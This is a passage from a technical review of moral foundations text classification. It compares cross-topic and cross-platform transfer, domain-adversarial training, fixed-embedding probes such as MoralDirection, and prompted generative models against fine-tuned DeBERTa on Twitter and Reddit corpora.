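Liscio and colleagues ran the most systematic test of what happens when the topic changes but the platform and labelling scheme stay the same. They used the seven collections in the Twitter corpus: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, hate speech, the 2016 US presidential election, MeToo and Hurricane Sandy. They treated each topic in turn as the new domain and the other six as the old ones.

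For each new topic, they trained a shared BERT classifier in four ways: on the old topics only, on the new topic only, on the old topics and then the new one, and on all seven together. They tested each of the 28 resulting models on both old and new topics. The classifier had eleven labels, one for each virtue and vice plus "nonmoral". The table shows F1 averaged over the seven choices of new topic.

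| Training | New topic, micro | New topic, macro | Old topics, micro | Old topics, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old topics only | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| New topic only | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Old topics, then new | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| All topics together | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| No training, always "nonmoral" | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

On average, a classifier that wasn't trained on a topic still does far better than a rule that labels every tweet nonmoral, but not on every topic. On the Baltimore protests, the transferred classifier had a micro-F1 of 0.63, slightly below the rule's 0.65.

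Adding data from the old topics to data from the new one raises macro-F1 from 0.47 to 0.53 and hardly changes micro-F1. The extra data therefore mainly helps with labels that are rare in the new topic, because the old topics contain more examples of them. The share of errors in which the classifier picks the wrong foundation also falls, from 38.5% to 33.1%.

A classifier already trained on six topics needed labels for only 10% of the tweets on a seventh, about 500, to match one trained from scratch on 90% of them. This is the most useful result for a researcher with a small budget, because a small team can realistically label 500 tweets but may not be able to label 4,500.

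As the weights adapt to new data during the further training, the model loses some of what it learned before, which machine learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Macro-F1 on the old topics fell from 0.66 to 0.55 on average. Even training on 10% of the new topic's data lowered it by 0.07.

The drop in performance depended on the new topic. Macro-F1 on the old topics fell from 0.62 to 0.55 after further training on Black Lives Matter, and from 0.66 to 0.42 after further training on hate speech. Nearly all the tweets in the hate speech collection are labelled nonmoral, so training on them probably teaches the classifier to give that label too readily. The errors fit this explanation. Across all topics, tweets with a moral label that the classifier labelled nonmoral made up 26% of errors on the old topics before further training and 39% after.

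Training on the old and new data together avoids forgetting, provided the researcher still has the old data. Forgetting matters for a classifier that has to work on both old and new material, such as one that tracks moral language over several years, but not for one that only has to label a new archive.

### Transfer between platforms

Changing platforms is harder because text length, users and often the labelling scheme all change. Trager and colleagues trained separate BERT classifiers on Twitter and Reddit and tested each on both. To make the comparison fairer, they first reduced the Twitter corpus to the same number of examples per label as the Reddit corpus. The table gives the F1 scores.

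| Foundation | Twitter test, Twitter training | Twitter test, Reddit training | Reddit test, Reddit training | Reddit test, Twitter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.58 (equality), 0.37 (proportionality) | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

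Performance on Twitter falls most for fairness, partly because the Reddit annotators labelled equality and proportionality instead. Trager and colleagues counted a tweet as fairness if the Reddit classifier flagged either. The classifier was right about 76% of the tweets it flagged but found only 23% of the fairness tweets. A lower threshold might find more of them, so the F1 of 0.35 probably understates how much the classifier had learned about fairness.

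How well a model transfers between platforms can depend on the direction. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) tested BERT and a smaller version, DistilBERT, in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*. They report that transfer from Twitter to Reddit reduces micro-F1 by 14.9%, while transfer from Reddit to Twitter reduces it by only 1.5%.

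Trager and colleagues' figures are consistent with this if we compare each classifier's scores on the two platforms. Leaving out fairness, the Twitter classifier's average score falls from 0.63 on Twitter to 0.35 on Reddit, and the Reddit classifier's falls from 0.50 on Reddit to 0.39 on Twitter. But a researcher with an archive of tweets needs to compare a classifier trained on Reddit with one trained on tweets. That gap is 0.24, while the equivalent gap for Reddit comments is 0.15. Transfer from Reddit to Twitter shows the smaller loss in the first comparison but the larger loss in the second, because classifiers trained and tested on Twitter score higher in the first place.

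An average over foundations can also hide uneven failures. Naranbat and colleagues found that the share of posts flagged for authority differed by 22 to 23 percentage points between groups, which could be correct if authority is more common in one of them. They also found a more worrying gap of 40 to 41 points on a measure that compares error rates. Loyalty was the most stable label across platforms.

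Newer encoders also perform considerably worse on a platform they weren't trained on. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* includes results for DeBERTa-v3, trained for three epochs (passes through the data) with the first two layers frozen. On tweets, the average AUC over five foundations was 0.89 after training on Twitter and 0.76 after training on Reddit. On Reddit comments, it was 0.87 after training on Reddit and 0.78 after training on Twitter. Even on the unfamiliar platform, the classifiers ranked posts much better than chance.

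Nguyen and colleagues tested Mformer on four other datasets without further training. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.86 on arguments from online debates, 0.70 to 0.80 on the short social rules in Social Chemistry 101, and 0.65 to 0.75 on those in the Moral Integrity Corpus. On the Moral Foundations Vignettes it reached 0.95 for authority but only 0.75 for loyalty, slightly below logistic regression. Mformer tended to give high authority scores to the vignettes it misjudged, such as one in which a head cheerleader boos her own school's team.

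Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Mformer gave the rule "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" a high fairness score, but the rule isn't labelled as fairness in the dataset. Low scores on the two rule datasets could therefore reflect poor transfer, noisy labels or both.

### Domain-adversarial training

Sources differ in vocabulary and in how often each foundation appears. Tweets about Covid-19, for example, mostly express care or harm. A classifier trained on several collections could learn to associate pandemic vocabulary with care, which would be useless on tweets about gun laws. Domain-adversarial training is meant to prevent this by removing information about the source from the encoder's vectors.

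Guo and colleagues use domain-adversarial training in DAMF, the Domain Adapting Moral Foundation inference model. A BERT encoder feeds two classifiers, one that predicts the moral labels and one that predicts which dataset the text came from. The second classifier learns to identify the dataset as accurately as possible, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that help the moral classifier but make the dataset as hard as possible to identify.

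Write *E* for the encoder, *M* for the moral classifier and *D* for the source classifier. The objective is:

min over *E*, *M*; max over *D*: *L*_moral(*E*, *M*) − λ *L*_source(*E*, *D*) + *R*

*L*_moral is the weighted cross-entropy for the moral labels, and *L*_source is the source classifier's loss. Because of the minus sign, *D* maximises the whole expression by making *L*_source small, while *E* minimises it by making *L*_source large. In practice, a gradient reversal layer does this in a single pass by leaving the vectors unchanged on their way to *D* and flipping the sign of the gradient on its way back to *E*.

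The number λ controls how strongly the encoder hides the source. If λ is too large, the encoder can erase moral information along with everything else. Guo and colleagues therefore train for 15 epochs before switching on the source classifier, then increase λ gradually from zero. The term *R* also guards against this by penalising the model if a layer added after BERT changes the vectors too much, or if the original BERT vectors become hard to reconstruct from the new ones.

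The DAMF experiments covered 28 combinations of training and test data, drawn from the Twitter corpus, Covid-19 tweets, tweets by members of Congress and news articles. In every combination, the classifier was trained without labels from the test source. The next table shows average results, measured with a form of F1 that gives common labels more influence. AFLite is a simpler method that discards training texts that a weak classifier can label too easily.

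| System | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned BERT with AFLite | 0.30 |
| DAMF with an unweighted loss | 0.31 |
| Full DAMF | 0.37 |

Full DAMF beats fine-tuned BERT in all 28 combinations, but adversarial training accounts for only about a third of the average gain. The rest appears when Guo and colleagues add weights for rare labels to the loss, which any encoder could use. They didn't test BERT with the weighted loss alone, so we can't tell how much adversarial training would add to weighting alone.

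DAMF also had the advantage of using unlabelled texts from the target source to train its source classifier. Researchers can do this if they already have the full archive they want to label, but not if they need a classifier ready for texts they haven't yet collected.

The weighted loss could produce many false positives. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained DAMF on Covid-19 tweets and tested it on 370 tweets by members of Congress. Without weights, DAMF found no examples of six of the ten labels. Weighting the loss let it find some of each, but for authority its recall was 0.97 and its precision 0.12. Since only 36 of the tweets expressed authority, it must have flagged about 290 of the 370. Its F1 of 0.21 was barely above the 0.18 it would have got by flagging every tweet.

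Preniqi and colleagues report an in-domain test, which Guo and colleagues do not. Both versions of MoralBERT give rare labels extra weight, so comparing them gives a better idea of what the adversarial part contributes. The table averages F1 over ten virtues and vices.

| Test | Standard MoralBERT | Adversarial MoralBERT |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain: Twitter, Reddit and Facebook together | 0.45 | 0.48 |
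| Out-of-domain: Facebook, after training on Twitter and Reddit | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training helped no more out-of-domain than in-domain, although it was meant to help with unfamiliar text. Preniqi and colleagues call the out-of-domain improvement marginal. In-domain, the largest gains were for betrayal (0.32 to 0.40) and loyalty (0.57 to 0.64). Some scores fell, including the one for oppression (0.45 to 0.40), which they tested separately on a smaller set of labels.

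The DAMF and MoralBERT results suggest that hiding the source adds roughly 0.02 or 0.03 to F1. That is much less than Liscio and colleagues gained by labelling a few hundred texts from the new topic, although they only tested transfer between topics within Twitter. Researchers who can't get any new labels can also give some training texts more weight than others, as Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022) did in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* to adapt a classifier to a new social movement.

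### Why F1 scores from different studies don't form a ranking

Higher scores from DeBERTa in 2025 don't necessarily show progress over the scores above, most of which date from 2022 to 2024 and describe BERT or RoBERTa. For care on Reddit, Trager and colleagues report an F1 of 0.62 with BERT, while *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* reports 0.71 with DeBERTa. The newer encoder might be better, but the two studies used different labels, which could also explain the difference.

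Trager and colleagues label a comment as care if at least half its annotators chose care, as they did for about 13% of comments. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* requires only one annotator, as do Nguyen and colleagues, who find care in 26.5% of comments. A classifier that finds 80% of the care comments and wrongly flags 10% of the others under either rule would have a precision of about 0.54 and an F1 of 0.65 if 13% of comments are care, but 0.74 and 0.77 if 26.5% are. The labelling rule alone could produce a larger gap than the one between BERT and DeBERTa.

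The way researchers average F1 matters as much. In-domain, standard MoralBERT scores either 0.45 or 0.71 from the same predictions. The lower score measures how well it finds each virtue or vice. The higher one, which Preniqi and colleagues call macro-F1, averages this with how well it recognises texts that lack the label, which is easy because most texts do. Liscio and colleagues use macro-F1 to mean an average over eleven labels, so their 0.66 measures something different from MoralBERT's 0.71.

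Merging labels also changes the task. A classifier with one label for care and harm only has to recognise that a tweet about violence belongs to that foundation, whereas MoralBERT has to tell whether the tweet expresses care or harm. The Reddit annotators didn't record this distinction, so Preniqi and colleagues assigned it using a program that scores how positive or negative a text is.

AUC doesn't change just because a foundation is more or less common, but it does depend on the texts and labels. The results for Mformer and the DeBERTa classifier are easier to compare than most, because both studies report AUC on the Twitter corpus and count a foundation as present if any annotator chose it. Mformer scored 0.91 for authority and 0.90 for fairness, while DeBERTa scored 0.90 and 0.91. The training data and test splits differed, but these results give little sign that a newer encoder has improved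 in-domain recognition.

A proper ranking would need every system to label the same texts, with the same labels and the same rule for setting thresholds. *Less Is Moral* comes closer to this by evaluating Mformer and MoralBERT alongside prompted and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini. The paper dates from September 2026 and still uses these two encoders as baselines, which suggests that no later encoder has clearly replaced them.

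## Classifying from fixed embeddings

Feature extraction leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a small classifier on the vectors it produces, called embeddings. A classifier that only computes weighted sums is called a linear probe. Feature extraction takes little compute and works on very small datasets, but fine-tuning has recognised foundations better when researchers had a few thousand labelled tweets.

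### What the small classifier learns

For each foundation *c*, a linear classifier multiplies the numbers in a text's vector *u* by weights of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*z*_c = *w*_c · *u* + *b*_c

The sigmoid function then turns *z*_c into a score, as in a fine-tuned classifier, but training changes only the weights *w* and the constants *b*. For five foundations, training sets 3,845 numbers, about one for every 28,600 weights in the smaller BERT. Zangari and colleagues describe the larger BERT as having 340 million weights and producing vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the total rises only to 5,125.

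The encoder also processes each text only once, rather than three times as in fine-tuning for three epochs. Vectors for the 35,108 tweets in the Twitter corpus take up about 108 megabytes at four bytes per number. A researcher can therefore merge two labels, or give a rare one more weight, and retrain the classifier on a laptop.

Researchers can get one vector for a whole text by averaging BERT's token vectors or by using S-BERT. S-BERT is a version of BERT trained further on pairs of sentences, but it still counts as fixed here because that training used no moral labels.

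### Vignettes and film clips

Xie and colleagues tried the method on 132 vignettes and on descriptions of 69 film clips, each showing a violation of one foundation. They trained four standard classifiers on S-BERT vectors and on each of four simpler text representations. Two of the simpler ones use GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every context. The table shows accuracy on texts held out from training.

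| Representation | Vignettes, mean of four classifiers | Vignettes, logistic regression | Film clips, mean of four classifiers | Film clips, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-BERT vector | 57.7% | 65.8% | 44.6% | 49.2% |
| GloVe vector of the main verb | 45.7% | 58.6% | 41.7% | 47.6% |
| Average GloVe vector | 29.3% | 32.3% | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| Distance to moral word lists | 32.0% | 32.3% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
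| Emotion ratings of the words | 21.0% | 23.3% | 35.9% | 38.0% |

S-BERT does best throughout, but its lead on the film clips is small. With logistic regression, it beats using the main verb alone by less than two percentage points, or about one clip out of 69.

Xie and colleagues give the chance level as 10%. That is right for their third dataset, 500 descriptions of behaviour in ten categories, but guessing among five foundations would be right 20% of the time, and always choosing the most common foundation would score higher still. On the film clips, logistic regression scores 38.0% with three different representations, which suggests that it predicted the most common foundation every time. If so, S-BERT's average of 44.6% is only about 7 points above that baseline. The result for the 500 behaviours is more convincing, with S-BERT averaging 48.2% and the main verb 30.3%.

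Individual words cause many errors. The logistic regression classifier labelled "A guy cheats his family out of their money and property" as fairness instead of loyalty, presumably because of "cheats". It also mishandled some negations, labelling a refusal to serve a badly dressed customer as charitable.

### Predicting a person's concerns

*Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2021) used fixed vectors to predict people's scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) rather than the labels of texts. The two can differ because someone who cares a lot about sanctity may write mostly about family and church picnics, and a text classifier could correctly label none of those posts as appealing to sanctity.

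The 2,691 participants had written an average of about 40 Facebook posts each. Kennedy and colleagues computed a BERT vector for every post and averaged each participant's vectors. They then fitted an elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights and can set some to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in questionnaire scores each representation explained among people held out from training. Guessing the average score for everyone would explain about 0%, and perfect prediction would explain 100%.

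| Representation | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, original moral dictionary | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Word counts, MFD 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| GloVe vectors | 7.2% | 2.9% | 10.9% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| BERT vectors | 8.8% | 3.2% | 11.7% | 18.8% | 20.9% |

Embeddings clearly beat counts of moral words, but BERT improves significantly on GloVe only for care. Even the best result, which explains 20.9% of the variation in sanctity scores, is too weak for judging individuals because it reduces the typical error by only about 11% compared with guessing the average.

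The differences between foundations partly reflect the questionnaire, because noisy scores are harder to predict. The questionnaire's internal consistency, which measures how well the items for a foundation agree with each other, rises from 0.64 for fairness to 0.87 for sanctity, and the five foundations come in the same order as in the BERT results. But if we treat internal consistency as the share of the variation that isn't noise, BERT still explains only 5% of that share for fairness, compared with 24% for sanctity.

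Moral word counts may do badly because people rarely use such words. PsyPost's *everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed study finds* describes research in which only 2.2% of Facebook posts contained moral language. At that rate, a person with 40 posts would have written about one that contained any. Fairness made up nearly half of the moral content in that research, yet Kennedy and colleagues found it the hardest concern to predict. How often people mention a foundation may therefore be a poor guide to how much they care about it.

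### MoralDirection

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a single direction in an encoder's vectors that separates right actions from wrong ones. Their method, MoralDirection, has four steps:

1. Choose verbs for good, neutral and bad actions, such as "help", "lie" and "steal", and put each into several question templates, such as "Should I lie?"
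2. Turn every question into an S-BERT vector and average the vectors for each verb.
3. Use principal component analysis to find *m*, the direction of length one along which the verbs' vectors vary most. Since only the verb changes between questions, this should mainly reflect the moral contrast between the verbs.
4. Score any new phrase by projecting its vector *u* onto that direction.

The projection multiplies matching numbers and adds the results:

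score(*u*) = *u* · *m*

If vectors had only two numbers and *m* were (0.6, 0.8), a phrase with the vector (−0.5, −0.5) would score −0.30 − 0.40 = −0.70. Schramowski and colleagues rescale the scores so that "killing people" gets −1.

The scores' correlation with people's yes-or-no answers to questions about actions was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 online participants. The method can take context into account, giving "killing time" a score of 0.4. But it gives "eating meat" −0.6, while the online participants' answers average 0.8 on the same scale.

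The principal component analysis uses no labels for which verbs are good, but the choice of verbs still provides moral information. The first component explained 25.6% of the variation for the chosen verbs and an average of 14.7% for randomly sampled ones. With random verbs, the scores correlated at most moderately with people's answers.

### MoralDirection in five languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) applied the method to English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They machine-translated the verbs and questions, then tested the multilingual encoder XLM-R and a separate encoder for each language. The table shows how well the scores correlated with the answers Schramowski and colleagues had collected.

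| Vectors | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, averaged token vectors | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language encoders, averaged token vectors | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language encoders after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

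The sentence training made the method work in every language, although it used no moral labels, only pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. Averaged token vectors may still contain moral information. Principal component analysis finds only the largest differences between vectors, and a classifier trained on moral labels could find a weaker pattern.

The high correlations don't show that the encoders learned each culture's norms. Hämmerl and colleagues compared every language with the same set of human answers. Schramowski and colleagues had collected those answers, none of them specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers.

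To test longer text, Hämmerl and colleagues scored film subtitles in two languages at a time and read the 500 pairs whose scores differed most in each comparison. They found many mistakes caused by single words. XLM-R gave "Pure poison" −0.69 in English but gave the German equivalent, "Pures Gift", 0.65, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English "gift". "Traitors like you!" scored 0.72 in English, perhaps because "like you" sounds friendly. These are the worst cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often such errors occur.

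Negation also caused repeated failures. On a moral questionnaire, agreeing that people should not do something disgusting expresses concern for sanctity, but an encoder that reacts mainly to "disgusting" will give the statement a low score. Hämmerl and colleagues removed "not" or "never" from two MFQ statements and reversed the scores. They also reworded statements that condemned an action, because the encoders often scored the condemnation as low as the action itself.

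Even after these changes, none of the encoders' profiles matched the average human answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China. The order of the foundations didn't match either, and the differences between languages didn't correspond to those between the human samples. Those samples were mostly educated and left-leaning, so they are an imperfect standard.

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), a study of newer multilingual models, reports that foundation scores depend on both the language and the model, and takes this as evidence against models imposing English norms on every language. But Hämmerl and colleagues also found differences between languages, and these didn't match the differences between human speakers, so a model's answers in another language can differ from its English ones without resembling those of the people who speak that language.

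### Why one axis can't give a foundation profile

MoralDirection gives each text a single number, while a foundation profile needs one for each foundation. In the two-number example above, the vectors (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.1, −0.05) both score −0.70. One might represent betraying a friend and the other eating off a corpse. The score marks both as wrong but loses the information that could distinguish a loyalty violation from a sanctity violation.

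Hämmerl and colleagues obtained five numbers by averaging the scores of the questionnaire items for each foundation. Apart from the reversed items, this amounts to averaging the vectors for foundation *f* and projecting the result onto the same direction as before:

*s*_f = mean(*u* for the items of *f*) · *m*

All five numbers therefore measure how good or bad the items sound. A low loyalty score could mean that the encoder gives loyalty little weight, but it could equally mean that the loyalty items contain more unpleasant words.

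Separating the foundations requires a direction for each, such as the weights *w*_c of a linear classifier or the directions that Yu and colleagues use for both measurement and activation steering. Even with these directions, the scores show which foundations a text expresses, not which ones the model favours in its own answers.

### Embeddings tuned on moral labels

Some researchers first fine-tune the encoder on moral labels and then keep it fixed. Later users can treat its vectors like other fixed embeddings.

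Vecerdea, Murukannaiah and Liscio, in *Moral Embeddings*, tuned S-BERT on the Twitter corpus with a triplet loss. Each training example has three tweets: an anchor *a*, a tweet *p* that shares a moral label with it, and a tweet *n* that lacks that label. The loss compares the distances *d* between their vectors:

*L* = max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + margin)

Suppose the margin is 1, the matching tweet is 0.8 away from the anchor and the other tweet is 1.1 away. The loss is 0.7, so training pulls the matching tweet closer and pushes the other away. The loss is zero at distances of 0.4 and 1.6, so this example no longer changes the encoder.

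Vecerdea and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the fixed vectors. Over the whole corpus, with eleven labels, tuning S-BERT raised macro-F1 from 0.58 to 0.63. But when they tuned S-BERT on six topics and trained the small network on the seventh, tuning raised macro-F1 for only one topic, All Lives Matter, and lowered it for five. Tuning also removes much of the computational advantage of fixed vectors, because it took about four minutes per pass through the corpus, compared with two seconds for the small network.

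*Constructing a Pluralist Moral Sentence Embedding Space using Contrastive Learning* (Park, 2023) compared a similar method with ordinary fine-tuning. Park set aside a tenth of the Twitter corpus for the final stage, trained each classifier on about 2,800 of those tweets, and tested it on the rest. Park had first trained two of the systems in the table on the other nine-tenths of the corpus. SimCSE, like S-BERT, produces sentence vectors.

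| System | Earlier training on nine-tenths of the corpus | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on fixed SimCSE vectors | No | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | No | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Linear classifier on morally tuned SimCSE vectors | Yes | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Yes | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Moral tuning greatly improves the SimCSE vectors, though fine-tuned BERT still performs better. The improvement depends on the labels. When Park tuned SimCSE on the same tweets without the labels, macro-F1 was 0.36, slightly lower than with no tuning.

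The fixed vectors in *Moral Embeddings* gave a macro-F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.39 for Park's. Vecerdea and colleagues used a different encoder, a slightly larger classifier and about ten times as many labelled tweets, so Park's poor result doesn't rule out classifying from fixed vectors.

### When to keep the encoder fixed

The clearest reason to use fixed embeddings is limited computing power. They reduce computation only modestly for a single classifier based on BERT, which is small by current standards. The reduction matters more when the model has billions of weights, or when a researcher wants to try many sets of labels on the same archive.

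Having a small dataset is a weaker reason to use fixed embeddings than it seems. With about 2,800 labelled tweets, Park's fine-tuned BERT beat the linear classifier on untuned vectors by 0.16 in macro-F1. Fixed embeddings seem more suitable for a dataset as small as the 132 vignettes, but Xie and colleagues didn't compare them with a fine-tuned encoder. Liscio and colleagues needed only about 500 labelled tweets to adapt a classifier already trained on other moral topics, so a team with that many may do better to continue training such a classifier.

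With plenty of labels, fixed vectors can come fairly close to fine-tuning, as logistic regression did in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. That may be good enough for choosing which posts a person should read first.

Larger generative models might narrow the gap. Yu and colleagues found separable directions for the foundations in 14 such models, which suggests a linear probe could work well. But they used short scenarios written to violate particular foundations, while a real post may appeal to several foundations or none. A direct test would be to fit a probe to a large model's fixed vectors, fine-tune the same model on the same labelled posts, and compare the two on posts from another platform.

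## Prompting generative models to recognise moral foundations

Researchers can also prompt a generative model to identify the foundations a text expresses, without training it for the task. Fine-tuned models match human labels better on the kind of text they were trained on. On other kinds of text, they lose most of this advantage, and a well-prompted generative model sometimes does better.

### What the prompts contain

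In their simplest prompt, Chen and colleagues ask the model about one foundation at a time. To test the sentence "You don't report a friend's mistake to the boss" for loyalty, a researcher would name that foundation, ask whether the text expresses it, tell the model to answer only with 1 or 0, and then give the sentence. The researcher would repeat this for the other four foundations.

The main prompt, all@once, covers all five moral foundations in one request. It names each foundation as a pair, such as Loyalty/Betrayal, and tells the model to mark it 1 if the text involves it and 0 if not. The text comes next, followed by a blank form with one space per foundation. If the annotators chose only loyalty, the correct answer is 1 for loyalty and 0 for the rest.

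Both are zero-shot prompts. The few-shot version adds up to five labelled texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news. One is a news sentence about a lawsuit over broken promises to revive a neighbourhood, labelled as fairness, loyalty and authority. Another is a comment that people have overreacted to a disease, labelled 0 for all five foundations to show the model that a text may express none. Researchers can also define each foundation, or put a short reason before each label in the examples so that the model gives reasons too.

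To calculate AUC, Chen and colleagues turn the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, assigns to the two possible answers into a graded score:

score = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₀)

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.697 and "0" a probability of 0.301, the score is 0.70. DeepSeek's service returned the same placeholder instead of a probability for every candidate answer, so the team couldn't calculate AUC for DeepSeek-V3.

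### Six generative models on Reddit comments

In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla and colleagues (2025) tested six generative models on the Reddit corpus with two zero-shot designs. The single prompt asks whether a comment is moral and, if so, which foundations it expresses. The double prompt splits this into two steps, and the model gets the second question only if it answers that the comment is moral. The table shows F1 averaged over the five foundations, with more weight on common ones.

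| Model | Single prompt | Double prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral (8 × 7 billion) | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3 (70 billion) | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

GPT-4 benefits from the extra step because it classed too many comments as moral when it answered both questions at once. Its accuracy in judging whether a comment is moral at all rose from 73% to 86%.

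With the better prompt for each foundation, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.69 for care, 0.53 for fairness, 0.42 for loyalty, 0.37 for purity and 0.30 for authority. With the double prompt, it found 67% of the authority comments, but only 19% of its authority labels were correct. It did better on comments on everyday moral life (0.61) than on US politics (0.49), where the annotators agreed less.

The few-shot tests covered only Mistral and Mixtral and added 6 or 12 randomly chosen examples to the single prompt. Twelve examples raised Mixtral's average F1 from 0.43 to 0.48. Most of the gain came from care, which rose from 0.55 to 0.64, while loyalty fell slightly. Mistral seems to gain more, but its zero-shot scores are unreliable. Its recall for care is reported as 0.51 on everyday comments, 0.26 on politics and 0.17 on the two together, which is impossible because the combined recall must lie between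 the other two.

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* criticises this study for using a single dataset, removing ambiguous comments and handling disagreement between annotators in a non-standard way. The first two points are fair. Bulla and colleagues dropped the comments on French politics because annotators agreed too little on them. They also dropped comments with only one annotator, comments whose annotators were unsure, and comments that some annotators called moral and others non-moral. About a third of the corpus remained. The filtering probably raised the scores, but all six models were tested on the same comments, so it matters less for their ranking.

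The third point is weaker. Bulla and colleagues used a majority vote, much like Trager and colleagues, who built the corpus. They also compared the models with individual annotators under the same conditions, because a majority label is a poor standard when people often disagree.

A bigger limitation for choosing between prompting and fine-tuning is that the study includes no model fine-tuned on moral labels. The BERT classifiers that Trager and colleagues trained on the same corpus offer a rough comparison. Leaving out fairness, which those classifiers split into two categories, GPT-4 beats them only on care, even though it was tested on cleaner comments.

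### Claude and GPT models against DeBERTa

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* compares DeBERTa, fine-tuned on moral labels, with five prompted models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same texts. The table shows F1 for DeBERTa and two of the prompted models. A simple prompt asks for the foundations, and a revised one also pushes the model to find more of them, but the paper does not include the text of either prompt.

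| Test text | DeBERTa, trained on the same platform | DeBERTa, trained on the other platform | Claude Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | Claude Sonnet 3.7, revised prompt | GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reddit** | | | | | |
| Care | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Loyalty | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
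| Sanctity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| *Average* | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| **Twitter** | | | | | |
| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Sanctity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| *Average* | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

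The paper concludes that fine-tuning remains superior to prompting. This is clearly true in-domain, where DeBERTa beats every prompted model on every foundation. But a researcher with an unlabelled archive usually has to rely on a classifier trained on other data, and the margin is then much smaller. For care on Reddit, DeBERTa falls from 0.706 to 0.615 when its training data come from Twitter, while Sonnet 3.7 scores 0.616. DeBERTa's average lead over Sonnet 3.7 with the simple prompt shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02 on Reddit and from 0.20 to 0.06 on Twitter. The revised prompt removes almost all of the remaining gap on Twitter.

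Most of the prompted models' errors are omissions. With the simple prompt, Sonnet 3.7 finds only 29% of the tweets that express loyalty. The revised prompt raises this to 56% and F1 from 0.40 to 0.51, but lowers precision from 0.64 to 0.47. On Reddit, the same change raises recall for loyalty from 0.42 to 0.74 but lowers precision from 0.35 to 0.20, so F1 falls.

In these cases the revised prompt acts much like a lower threshold. It helps on Twitter, where about 31% of texts carry a loyalty label, and hurts on Reddit, where only 11% do. But prompts can also improve precision and recall together, as the revised prompt did for GPT-4o-mini on fairness in the Twitter data, where F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.56.

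The paper's results for o4-mini with the revised prompt on Reddit should be ignored. They match Claude 3.5 Haiku's to the third decimal on every measure, almost certainly because of a copying error.

### How DeBERTa's thresholds affect the margin

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* doesn't explain how it turned DeBERTa's scores into labels. Its tables give recall and the false-negative rate, the share of true examples that the classifier misses. At any one threshold, the two must add up to 1, but for care on Reddit, DeBERTa's are 0.720 and 0.156, which add up to 0.876. In the comparison with the simple prompt, the two rates don't add up to 1 in 20 of the 24 DeBERTa rows, but they do for the prompted models.

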